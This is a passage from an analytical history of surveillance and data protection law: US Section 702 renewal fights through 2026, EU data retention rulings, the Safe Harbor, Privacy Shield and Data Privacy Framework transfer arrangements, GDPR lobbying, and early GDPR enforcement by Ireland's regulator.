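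Deadlines were more useful when new information had become public. Because of the Snowden disclosures, opponents used the 2015 expiry date to refuse a simple renewal. Section 702 came up for renewal again in 2024, after the surveillance court had found that the FBI had improperly searched for information about Americans, including protesters and political donors. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212-212 tie. Congress did pass smaller reforms, 56 by the count in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), and extended the law for only two years.

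The FBI's searches for Americans fell by about 90 percent, from roughly 57,000 in the year to November 2023 to about 5,500 the following year, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Lawfare attributes the drop to both the 2024 law and the FBI's own measures. The FBI's measures probably accounted for a large share of it, since the bureau had tightened its systems before the law passed and searches were already falling steeply. But the FBI also knew that Congress would soon vote on the programme, which gave it a reason to behave better.

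### Section 702 and the Board in late 2026

The extension agreed in 2024 ran out in April 2026. Congress moved the deadline by 10 days and then by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026), while the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. The second extension came with a request that the government release a secret 17 March court opinion on the programme, so that senators could use it in their debate (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). By 22 June the government had apparently not published it.

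On 5 June seven Republicans joined Democrats to block a renewal of section 702 in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, and section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

Concern for privacy was only part of the reason Democratic support for renewing the surveillance power collapsed. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes the collapse, which came just after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked as a mortgage official, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Some Democrats who had been willing to trust earlier administrations with the power did not trust this one. Their distrust would not have affected the law if the power had no expiry date.

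Supporters of renewal had made a strong security argument. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported the government's statement that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on section 702. That figure shows that analysts use the information a great deal, but not how much they would lose if they needed a court order for each target, or a warrant to search the data for Americans. Some supporters also claimed that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. That was wrong, as *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, a paper by reform advocates at the Brennan Center, had pointed out beforehand. The surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March, and the law allowed existing orders to remain in force after it lapsed.

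A more careful version of the warning was that communications companies might stop cooperating and go to court. The Congressional Research Service gives reasons to doubt this. Companies keep their immunity for obeying existing orders, and the court can still hold them in contempt if they refuse. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court read similar wording to mean that orders issued under that law remained binding.

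The real deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. If Congress has passed nothing by then, the government will generally have to return to individual court orders under the original 1978 procedure. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Their request shows that an expiry date can end a power Congress has granted but can't stop a president from claiming the same power without Congress, as Bush did in 2001.

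The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections gave supporters of renewal a reason to hurry. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported a plan to attach an extension to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees, were among those seeking renewal. Wyden opposed it without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. The main dispute is still whether searches for Americans should require a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* notes that a federal district judge supported such a requirement in December 2024, while the surveillance court has rejected it.

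The Board is in a worse position than it was during the debates of 2014 and 2015. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, which left it without a quorum. Two of them sued, and their case was before an appeals court in November 2026. That month, James (2026) noted in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that Trump had given no cause for firing them. Nothing suggests that a particular finding about surveillance prompted the firings. He also removed Democrats from other independent agencies, including the FTC, so a general wish for presidential control is the better explanation. The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. Even if the two members win, future members will know that a president may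 try to dismiss them over a report like the one of January 2014.

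## Data retention and transatlantic transfers in Europe, 2000–2026

In 2006 the American surveillance court secretly approved the bulk collection of telephone records, and the European Union openly passed a law requiring telephone and internet companies to keep similar records for possible police use. Since 2000 the European Commission has approved three successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, struck down the retention law and the first two transfer arrangements. Each judgment came years after the retention or transfers in question had begun, and much of that activity continued afterwards.

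### The Data Retention Directive

Traffic data record who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what people said. The 2002 ePrivacy Directive required companies to erase or anonymize these data once they were no longer needed to carry a message or send a bill. Member states could make exceptions to fight crime or protect national security, and several ordered companies to keep the data for the police.

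The Data Retention Directive of March 2006 turned this option into a duty. Every member state had to make companies keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The data included the numbers people called, the area a mobile phone was in, the name and address behind an internet connection, and records of unanswered calls. Companies did not have to keep the content of messages. Each country decided which crimes were serious enough to justify using the data and what procedure the police had to follow.

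Terrorist attacks sped the directive's passage. Bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people on 11 March 2004, and two weeks later EU leaders told ministers to examine rules on retention. After the London bombings of July 2005, ministers called for common measures "as soon as possible". The Commission published its proposal that September, and the European Parliament approved the law in December. The directive's preamble, which the CJEU's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) reproduces in part, refers to both declarations, so legislators relied on the security argument. But it also refers to a December 2002 statement in which ministers called communications data a valuable tool against organised crime. Governments already wanted the data before Madrid, so the bombings explain why the directive passed quickly better than they explain where the idea came from.

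The EU passed the Data Retention Directive, a policing measure, as a single-market law under Article 95 of its treaty. It had used the same article, then numbered 100a, to raise data protection standards through the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the new directive lowered them. The official reason for using single-market law was that telephone companies faced different storage duties, and so different costs, in different countries. A single-market law was also easier to pass because it needed only a qualified majority of governments and Parliament's approval. Police cooperation measures then required every government to agree, and one that France, Ireland, Sweden and Britain proposed in 2004 had stalled. Ireland voted against the directive and challenged its legal basis, but the CJEU dismissed the case in 2009 because the directive regulated what companies stored, not what the police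 did with it.

### Why the Court annulled it

Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, sued the Irish government in August 2006. Irish judges referred the case to the CJEU in 2012, and Austria's constitutional court referred a similar one brought by a provincial government and 11,130 people. By then the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and personal data, had become binding.

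The Court of Justice of the EU declared the Data Retention Directive invalid on 8 April 2014. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), written for the European Parliament's research service, summarises the court's reasoning. The court held that storing records of everyone's calls and movements interfered very seriously with fundamental rights, because such records allow precise conclusions about people's private lives. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help, but found that the directive interfered with those rights more than was strictly necessary.

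The directive covered everyone, including people with no connection to any crime and people with a duty of confidentiality, such as lawyers. It did not limit retention to a period, area or group linked to a threat. The police did not need approval from a court or other independent body to access the data. The directive gave no objective criteria for setting the retention period, which could be anywhere from six months to two years, and it let companies store the data outside the EU. The Court did not say that any one of these faults alone would have been enough to invalidate the directive.

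The CJEU accepted that the retained data were useful and rejected the directive for its breadth. It did not decide whether retention worked, although the American Oversight Board had decided that question for bulk telephone records three months earlier. A 2011 Commission evaluation, summarised in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), had found that about 90 percent of the retained data police requested was no more than six months old, and about 70 percent no more than three. Even on the Commission's own figures, the case for keeping everyone's records for two years was weak.

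### How countries kept retention going

The annulment ended the EU duty to retain data but left in place the national laws that implemented it. Britain passed an emergency act in July 2014 to preserve its own scheme. The Swedish telephone company Tele2 announced the day after the judgment that it would stop keeping the records, but the regulator ordered it to resume. Cases from both countries reached the CJEU, which ruled in December 2016 that the ePrivacy Directive barred national laws from requiring general retention to fight crime. Governments could still order targeted retention, for example of data from a particular area.

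Many governments disliked targeted retention. Estonia's argued that it was technically impractical and didn't meet investigators' needs. In 2020 the CJEU allowed an exception in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. Governments could order general retention for a limited time, subject to independent review, if they faced a genuine and present or foreseeable threat to national security.

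France has used this exception heavily. One scholar whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite accuses it of "creatively exploiting" the rule, because French authorities have affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994. This makes the time limit meaningless, but France's highest administrative and criminal courts have accepted the practice. Italy in practice keeps traffic data for up to six years in cases of terrorism and organised crime, three times the maximum under the annulled directive. Austria, Slovenia, Romania and the Netherlands, by contrast, have no general retention law for criminal investigations. Police there rely on data that companies keep for business reasons or on orders to preserve particular records, known as "quick freeze". The effect of the 2014 judgment on people's privacy therefore depends a great deal on where they live.

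The Court itself has since loosened its limits. In a second La Quadrature du Net case in 2024, it let countries require general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, to investigate even ordinary crimes. Companies must store the addresses so that nobody can combine them with other records to build a picture of someone's private life. Lawyers disagree about whether this was a change of direction or a narrow ruling about online copyright. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, proposed applying the same logic to all traffic and location data. According to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he still found that several of the Belgian rules at issue broke EU law because they did not keep the categories of data properly separate. His opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow it, governments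 could lawfully require general retention again, with technical safeguards replacing the old limits on whose data companies keep.

Germany has had no mandatory data retention in force since 2010, but the government is now trying to use the opening for IP addresses with a bill that would require internet providers to store them for three months. The Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) reports that experts disagreed sharply about the bill at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October. The bill was still before parliament in mid-November, when the small Pirate Party's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) called on members of parliament to reject it.

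### The Commission's new retention plans

The Commission has been considering a new EU law on data retention. A group of experts that it set up in 2023 recommended one, arguing mainly that differing national rules hamper cross-border investigations. The Commission's call for evidence in 2025 drew more than 5,000 responses, many of them strongly opposed, according to Bird & Bird's *Time to revisit data retention?*. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and possibly propose a law by the end of June. In July, *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) reported that the assessment was still unpublished and that a proposal looked less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. Most governments still supported EU legislation in principle.

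The economic argument has also reappeared. Telecoms companies complain that they must follow different rules in each country, which was the official reason for the 2006 directive. But they also object to the cost of long retention and want governments to compensate them. They don't consistently take either side of this dispute, because a single weak retention duty would suit them better than either a strict EU-wide law or the present mix of national rules.

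The evidence on whether retention prevents crime is still thin. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police forces could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. A 2026 study of eleven member states found that crime fell after countries introduced retention, though only after at least a year. The fall seemed to come from deterrence, since arrests and prosecutions did not explain it. This is the best quantitative support for the security argument so far, but the study covers 2000 to 2019, when much else about policing and crime also changed. It also doesn't show that general retention reduces crime more than quick freeze does, which is the comparison a necessity test requires.

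### Safe Harbor and the first Schrems judgment

The other dispute concerned data leaving Europe. The United States had no general data protection law, so American companies feared that the country would fail the 1995 directive's adequacy test and that European regulators would block transfers of their customer and staff records. Stopping the transfers would also have hurt European firms that used American suppliers.

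The Commission and the US Department of Commerce negotiated a compromise, Safe Harbor, which the Commission approved in July 2000. An American company could join by declaring that it followed seven principles, such as telling people why it collected their data and letting them see it. The FTC could act against a company that broke its promise. The European Parliament had asked for stronger remedies first, but the Commission approved Safe Harbor anyway.

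Safe Harbor addressed commercial misuse, and companies could depart from its principles where American national security required it. This exception attracted little attention until Snowden's disclosures in 2013 suggested how much data American agencies could get from technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the government could read it. The regulator refused to investigate because the Commission had already declared Safe Harbor adequate.

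Schrems took the refusal to court, and in October 2015 the CJEU annulled Safe Harbor. The court held that regulators must examine such complaints even if the Commission has approved a transfer. Protection abroad must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not necessarily identical. The Commission had never established that American law limited the government's access to Europeans' data, or that Europeans could challenge that access in court.

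### Privacy Shield and the second judgment

More than 4,000 companies had relied on Safe Harbor. European regulators said they would consider coordinated enforcement if negotiators had not reached a solution by the end of January 2016, and companies on both sides of the Atlantic pressed for a replacement. The American government wanted to protect transatlantic trade without giving up its surveillance programmes. It offered written assurances, based on a 2014 presidential directive, that it would limit its use of data collected in bulk. It also created an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In July 2016 the Commission approved the new arrangement, Privacy Shield, which included stricter rules for companies and a yearly review.

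Schrems had meanwhile learned that Facebook relied mainly on a different mechanism, standard contractual clauses. These are contract terms, approved in advance by the Commission, in which a foreign recipient promises to protect the data. He revised his complaint, and the Irish courts again sent questions to Luxembourg. In July 2020 the CJEU annulled Privacy Shield. The court found that surveillance under section 702 and a separate presidential order was not limited to what was strictly necessary. It also found that Europeans still had no effective remedy, because the ombudsperson belonged to the executive and could not issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) says both judgments were based on privacy and redress.

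The Court gave companies no transition period, but it left the standard clauses valid. A company using them now had to check that local law allowed the recipient to keep its promises. If it didn't, the company or a regulator had to stop the transfer. A contract between two companies can't bind the American government, so for data within reach of section 702 the clauses had much the same weakness as Privacy Shield. But few transfers stopped. The Irish regulator did not order Facebook's owner, Meta, to suspend its transfers until May 2023, when it also fined the company €1.2 billion, and a third arrangement took effect before Meta had to comply.

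### The Data Privacy Framework

President Biden and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the outline of that third arrangement in March 2022. Biden presented it as support for a transatlantic economic relationship worth $7.1 trillion. The two leaders also announced cooperation on gas supplies that day, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Good relations with Washington were unusually important to Europe that spring, but the talks had begun in 2020, and the legal gap alone gave both sides a reason to reach a deal.

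That October Biden signed an order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate for a list of objectives. The government also answered one of the objections to the ombudsperson by setting up a Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. However, the court sits within the Justice Department and depends on an order that a president can change without Congress. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the framework "largely a copy" of its predecessors. That understates the changes, since neither earlier arrangement gave Europeans a body that could order an agency to delete their data. The Commission approved the framework on 10 July 2023, and a day later Wery (2023) predicted in *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA* that the CJEU would probably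 annul it.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, challenged the framework within two months. Schrems had gone through the Irish courts, whereas Latombe sued directly in the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU. That route can be quicker, but a claimant must show that the decision affects him directly (EU Law Analysis, 2025). The General Court dismissed his case on the merits on 3 September 2025 without settling whether he had the right to sue, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*.

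Latombe appealed on 31 October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds. Two concern the review court. He argues that the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges leave them too dependent on the government, and that an executive order and a regulation are not enough to establish a tribunal by law. The other two concern bulk collection. He argues that an independent body should have to approve it in advance, and that the president should not be able to expand the list of permitted objectives in secret. The General Court had found review after collection sufficient. The disagreement over prior approval is the most important in the appeal, because American agencies would have to change how they work to meet that requirement, and a new complaints body would not satisfy it.

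The General Court judged the framework as it stood in July 2023. Since then, the Oversight Board, which was meant to help monitor the new safeguards, has lost its quorum. EU law also requires independent oversight of data protection, and the Commission referred to the FTC 259 times in its decision approving the framework, by noyb's count. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled on presidential dismissals in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner.

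The European Data Protection Board asked the Commission in July to review the framework. A Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, said in November that the assessment was continuing and that the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) also quotes an American official who saw no practical effect, since the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. That may be true at present, but a good enforcement record doesn't settle the legal question of whether a regulator counts as independent when the president can dismiss its members at will.

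On 19 November 2026, Latombe was still waiting for the CJEU's decision, and more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. Schrems was preparing a separate challenge based on the *Slaughter* ruling. Latombe's appeal is limited to points of law, so Schrems's case would be better suited to raising events after 2023.

### Passenger and bank records

The US government also asked for some European data directly. A law of November 2001 required airlines flying to the United States to hand over passenger name records, including itineraries, contact details and payment information. Airlines risked fines and losing their landing rights if they refused, but complying could break European law. The EU signed an agreement permitting the transfers in 2004. The European Parliament challenged it in court, and in 2006 the CJEU annulled the decisions behind the agreement, but only because the EU had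 used the wrong legal basis. The court let the transfers continue for four months while the two sides negotiated. A replacement agreement in 2007 allowed American authorities to keep the records for fifteen years, compared with generally three and a half under the first agreement.

Parliament had more influence once it could veto such agreements. After the 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly obtained records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. In 2009 SWIFT was about to move its European records out of the United States, so the Treasury needed the EU's permission to keep seeing them. Governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, the day before a new treaty gave Parliament a veto. Parliament still rejected the agreement in February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, despite appeals from the American secretaries of state and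 the treasury.

Five months later Parliament approved a revised agreement by a large majority. The EU's police agency, Europol, would check every American request, and a European official in Washington would monitor searches. The US Treasury still received data in bulk, because SWIFT could not pick out individual suspects' payments. In 2011 the body that supervised Europol's data protection found the requests too vague for Europol to check properly. Parliament's earlier refusal won real concessions on oversight, but the security argument prevailed on bulk transfers.

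### Why the practice outlasted the judgments

The CJEU struck down the retention directive after eight years, Safe Harbor after fifteen and Privacy Shield after four. The courts caused only part of this delay. The CJEU took 22 months to decide the Irish retention case, which had already spent more than five years in the courts there. During Safe Harbor's first thirteen years, no challenge to it reached the CJEU. Schrems won 28 months after filing his complaint, but he could hardly have filed it before Snowden revealed the US surveillance programmes.

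From July 2000 to the end of November 2026, the United States went without an approved arrangement for data transfers for less than four years in total, and transfers continued under contracts during those gaps. No regulator wanted to order a complete halt, because it would have cut off services that millions of Europeans used every day. The economic argument therefore influenced enforcement without anyone having to win it in court. On retention, governments could keep a national law in place until somebody challenged it, and then replace it with one that required a new challenge. Parliament asked the Commission in 2020 to take such governments to court, and campaigners were still asking it to do so in 2025.

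The judgments nevertheless improved the terms of data transfers. Schrems's first case led to an ombudsperson and his second to a review body with binding powers, and American presidents accepted limits on the surveillance of foreigners that they had not offered in 2000. Trade gave Washington a reason to make these concessions, because the CJEU had made access to European data depend on them. Protection weakened after the passenger records case, in which the Court ruled only on the legal basis and set no privacy standard for the negotiators to meet. American authorities ended up keeping the records more than four times as long as before.

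## Lobbying over the GDPR, 2012–2016

Edward Snowden's disclosures of June 2013, which led to the end of Safe Harbor, came in the middle of negotiations on the GDPR. The European Commission had proposed the GDPR in January 2012 to replace the 1995 directive. By the spring of 2013, the proposal's supporters feared that lobbyists would leave people with less protection than the directive already gave them. The law the EU adopted in April 2016 was weaker than the proposal in several places but allowed much larger fines.

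### The Commission's economic case

Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, argued for stricter rules largely on economic grounds. Member states had written the 1995 directive into national law in different ways, so a company with customers in ten countries might have to satisfy ten regulators. A regulation would apply directly in every member state. In an announcement reproduced in MediaLaws' *Commission proposes a comprehensive reform of data protection rules*, the Commission promised businesses savings of about €2.3 billion a year. Some of this would come from abolishing a duty to notify regulators of all data processing. Each company would also deal with a single data protection authority. IAPP's *European Commission publishes new framework on data protection* quotes Reding calling this "a one-stop shop."

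The second main argument for the regulation was that it would increase trust. The Commission cited a survey in which 75 percent of people did not feel in complete control of their data on social networks, and warned that this unease could stop the EU from getting half its population to shop online by 2015. Reding and Irish justice minister Shatter (2013) wrote that Europe needed a uniform law to "secure trust and generate growth".

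In *The Politics of Datafication*, Hildén (2019) compared four versions of the law with the position papers of companies and campaigners. Hildén calls the Commission's estimates of what the new duties would cost "wildly optimistic", partly because they assumed that 90 percent of larger companies already employed a data protection officer. The trust argument was also weak, because the survey showed that people were uneasy but not that a stricter law would make them shop more. But the economic case won some business support. European telecoms companies, for example, strongly favoured applying the law to foreign firms because they were competing with American ones.

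### The case against it

American officials began lobbying before the proposal was public. In December 2011 the US Department of Commerce telephoned senior Commission staff and circulated a note criticising a leaked draft, according to EDRi's *US lobbying against draft Data Protection Regulation* (2011). EDRi, an umbrella group for European digital rights campaigners, thought this was partly why several Commission departments gave the draft negative reviews. The published proposal omitted an article in the leaked draft that restricted foreign authorities' access to Europeans' data where EU law provided no basis for it.

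Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, collects the arguments that US officials and trade groups made against the regulation. William Kennard, the US ambassador to the EU, said it would "slow down transatlantic and global trade". A Commerce Department official told members of the European Parliament that it would lead to job losses, and a Justice Department official told them that it would make crime harder to fight. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, complained of "useless paper trails". The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU wanted changes "to make sure Europe remains a desirable place to do business", which Rossi reads as a threat to invest elsewhere.

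Some of this was wrong. Kennard claimed that companies would need explicit consent in every case, when consent was only one of six legal grounds for using data. Reding wrote to ask him to avoid such errors in future, as Access Now's *FOIA documents reveal intensity of US lobbying against the DPR* recounts.

National governments had different worries. The proposal would have let the Commission fill in details later by issuing its own binding rules, in 26 places by Hildén's count. Almost every government thought this was too many, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012). Belgium, the Czech Republic, Germany and Slovenia wanted another directive, which would have left more to national legislators. Britain's Ministry of Justice defended the notification duty that companies hated, because the fees helped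 to pay for the British regulator and losing them would have cut the budget for enforcement.

### What LobbyPlag found

The civil liberties committee led the European Parliament's work on the GDPR, with Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green and privacy activist, as chief negotiator. Members proposed more than 3,100 amendments. LobbyPlag, a project by activists including Max Schrems, judged that 1,263 of them would weaken privacy, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. It is hard to tell from these totals which amendments had a chance of passing.

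LobbyPlag's comparison of amendments with leaked lobbying papers was harder to dispute. Three British MEPs each took wording from lobbyists in 22 to 26 percent of the amendments they proposed, according to the Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*. The internal market committee, which had only an advisory role, adopted passages containing lobbyists' wording. EDRi's *Lobby groups take CTRL+V of data protection proposal* (2013) traces the committee's weaker definition of consent to Amazon and eBay, and its softer penalties to AmCham and DigitalEurope. Members on the left also copied wording, but from EDRi and the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom.

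Copied text shows whom politicians listened to, but not whether the lobbying changed the law. Hildén ran plagiarism software on the amendments that Parliament adopted and found few long passages from the leaked papers. Only one passage from AmCham's paper looked copied. But the software could not detect deletions. The Commission had proposed that consent should be invalid if there was a clear imbalance of power, such as between an employer and an employee. AmCham and two financial lobby groups asked Parliament to remove this clause, and Parliament did.

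### From proposal to final law

Parliament adopted its version in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, according to Hunton's *European Parliament adopts draft General Data Protection Regulation* (2014). The Council, where national governments negotiate, did not agree on its version until June 2015. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal that December.

| Provision | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council, 2015 | Final law, 2016 |
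|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €1 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | €100 million or 5% | Weaker penalties than the Commission's | €20 million or 4% |
| Consent | Always explicit | Always explicit, and as easy to withdraw as to give | "Unambiguous"; explicit only for sensitive data | "Unambiguous", by a clear affirmative act; explicit for sensitive data |
| Legitimate interest | The company's own interests; Commission could define them further | Third parties' interests added | Third parties' interests kept; direct marketing named as an example | As in the Council's version |
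| One-stop-shop | One lead authority; other authorities give opinions through a board | Stronger board, less power for the Commission | More power for the other national authorities | Lead authority drafts; the board settles disputes with binding decisions |

The lobbyists' clearest defeat was over fines. Hildén found that business groups fought penalties much harder than they fought consent rules, yet the maximum percentage fine doubled between the proposal and the final law. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected the larger fines to stop executives from treating privacy violations as minor offences. Businesses also feared collective lawsuits, but had more success there. The Commission left them out of its proposal, and the Council added that campaign groups could complain only on behalf of people who had asked them to, unless national law allowed more.

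The advertising industry succeeded in keeping "unambiguous" as the standard for consent. The word came from the 1995 directive, and some companies had taken it to mean that anyone who kept using a website had agreed. Reding wanted "explicit" instead, and her stated reason was that companies should not treat silence as consent. The final law still achieves most of that purpose because it requires a clear affirmative act.

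The legitimate interest provision was looser in the final law than in the Commission's 2012 proposal. Privacy International's *Our analysis of the European Commission's proposal* had already warned that even the proposed wording could be "a convenient loophole". But the 1995 directive had also covered the interests of third parties who received the data, so lobbyists blocked an improvement rather than removing existing protection. Much of what campaigners counted as weakening was also a blocked improvement.

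The Council did not always favour business. Parliament had accepted an industry proposal for lighter rules on "pseudonymous" data, in which a code replaces a person's name, though someone with other data can often work out who the person is. The final law has no separate category for such data. Companies also got 72 hours instead of 24 to report a data breach to the regulator. This looks like a concession, but it matched a proposal from EDRi, which worried about too many trivial reports.

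### Did Snowden save the law?

On 6 June 2013 Reding said the protection in the 1995 directive was her "absolute red line", which suggests she thought she might have to retreat that far. Snowden's first disclosures about American technology companies came the next day. In October the civil liberties committee approved a strict text with one vote against. Albrecht said the parties had agreed on his amendments in two hours, which surprised everybody.

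Rossi attributes the change to public attention, arguing that politicians rely on companies' expertise when few people follow an issue but fear voters when many do. Rossi measured attention by counting articles about internet privacy or the GDPR in leading newspapers in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain from January 2012 to March 2014. Coverage tripled after the disclosures. The timing fits this explanation well, and Albrecht's account supports it. The explanation's weak point is that nobody knows how many of the business amendments would have passed without the disclosures, because the lead committee had not voted on them before June 2013 and the chief negotiator opposed them.

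Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (MNC stands for multinational corporation), add that the leading companies' foreign origin mattered. American firms had money, expertise and European business allies, but once the public was watching, campaigners could present all of these as foreign interference. An earlier abstract, *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, describes the evidence as leaked business position papers and five main parts of the law. In a 2018 article for the politics site Good Authority, Kalyanpur and Newman say that European firms were "tainted by association". Their example is breach notification, which survived even though many firms wanted to abolish it. Hildén finds that example less convincing, because companies need to tell users about a breach only if the risk is high.

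If being foreign hurt the American firms' lobbying, European firms lobbying on their own should have done better. Hildén found that national publishers and direct marketing companies gained the most from the Council's version, which fits this prediction. But these firms could also lobby ministers at home, and the Council negotiated largely in private, so they might have done just as well if the American firms had been European.

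Neither account explains why there was a strong proposal to save. In *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, Laurer and Seidl (2020) trace the proposal's strength to existing data protection institutions, which strengthened advocates of data protection inside the Commission while it was drafting the law. They also mapped which of 103 actors took the same side in public debate. Before June 2013 the law's opponents formed the larger and more tightly connected group, and afterwards its supporters did. Laurer and Seidl argue that the disclosures gave politicians a reason to distance themselves from business and made the law a question of Europe's economic position in relation to the United States. Their map is good evidence of a change in what people said publicly, but weaker evidence of what governments did in negotiations.

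Rossi's interviewees named Germany as one of the GDPR's fiercest opponents in the Council. After the Snowden disclosures, Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly supported the law, but in December 2013 *Der Spiegel* quoted an anonymous source who said that Germany was still slowing it down. Hildén concludes that the disclosures had little effect on the Council, and that it usually won when it disagreed with Parliament. The Council's version had at least 48 exceptions for member states, by EDRi's count. Competitiveness was only one reason for them. The Council wanted to reduce companies' paperwork, and it adopted the "risk-based approach" that AmCham had requested, under which some duties apply only to high-risk uses of data. But many exceptions protected governments' own uses of data, and these annoyed multinationals that had hoped for one set of rules.

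Snowden's disclosures probably saved Parliament's version from serious weakening, but they don't explain most of the final law. Their influence is clearest in the maximum fine, which ended up closer to Parliament's 5 percent than to the Commission's 2 percent, and in the article on foreign authorities, which had disappeared after American lobbying. Parliament put a similar article back after the disclosures, and a version of it became Article 48.

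### The compromise over the one-stop-shop

Hildén describes the one-stop-shop as arguably the most widely supported idea in the proposal. Companies and campaigners both disliked inconsistent enforcement, but companies wanted to deal with one regulator, while campaigners wanted every regulator to be strict. Governments did not want to give up authority over their own citizens' data.

A central EU agency would have prevented one country's regulator from deciding for all the others, but the Commission had rejected the idea as too expensive and too inflexible. National authorities therefore took the lead. For Apple, Dropbox and Facebook, the lead authority was Ireland's. According to Kalyanpur and Newman, Ireland's relaxed approach to privacy enforcement had helped to attract such companies. Hildén cites press reports of a close relationship between Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl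 Sandberg, and the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny.

The final compromise kept the lead authority but let the other authorities overrule it. In one respect this strengthened the Commission's version, under which a lenient lead authority would have faced only opinions from its colleagues. But it also made every cross-border case a possible negotiation among national regulators. Helen Dixon, then leaving her post as Ireland's data protection commissioner, blamed "political and economic compromise" at "the 11th hour" in an interview reported by IAPP (2024). She said a smoother system would have let regulators handle many more cases. Dixon had an interest in blaming the law, since critics often accused her office of being slow, but her description of the compromise is fair.

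Legislators agreed on a maximum fine but not on how readily regulators should use it. They set no fixed deadline for a lead authority to produce a draft decision, and they left each authority's budget to its national government. The Irish government therefore had to decide how much to spend on policing some of the country's most valued foreign investors.

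## How the GDPR has been enforced since 2018

By January 2026, regulators across Europe had published about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), an annual count by a law firm. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had imposed €4.04 billion of this, more than all the other authorities combined. Yet critics accuse the DPC of going easy on the technology companies that bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue. The DPC's total is this high partly because other countries' regulators pushed it into imposing more than a third of that amount. It is less clear whether the DPC had proposed so much less because it was concerned about the Irish economy.

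### A cross-border case from complaint to appeal

The dispute over advertising on Facebook went through every stage of the one-stop-shop. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a Facebook user. It argued that Facebook had no valid legal ground for tracking its users to show them personalised advertising. Facebook's main EU establishment was in Dublin, so the Austrian authority passed the complaint to the DPC as lead authority.

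A lead authority investigates under its own country's procedural law. Other authorities count as "concerned" if the company also has an establishment in their country, if the case is likely to substantially affect people there, or if they received the complaint. For a service as widely used as Facebook, every authority in the EU was concerned. The lead authority must share relevant information with the concerned authorities and try to reach a consensus (Gentile and Lynskey, 2022, *Deficient by Design?*).

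The DPC circulated a draft decision in October 2021. Facebook had argued that its terms of service were a contract to supply a personalised service, including the advertising, and the GDPR lets a company use data it needs to perform a contract. The DPC accepted this argument. It found only that Facebook had not explained clearly enough what it was doing, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

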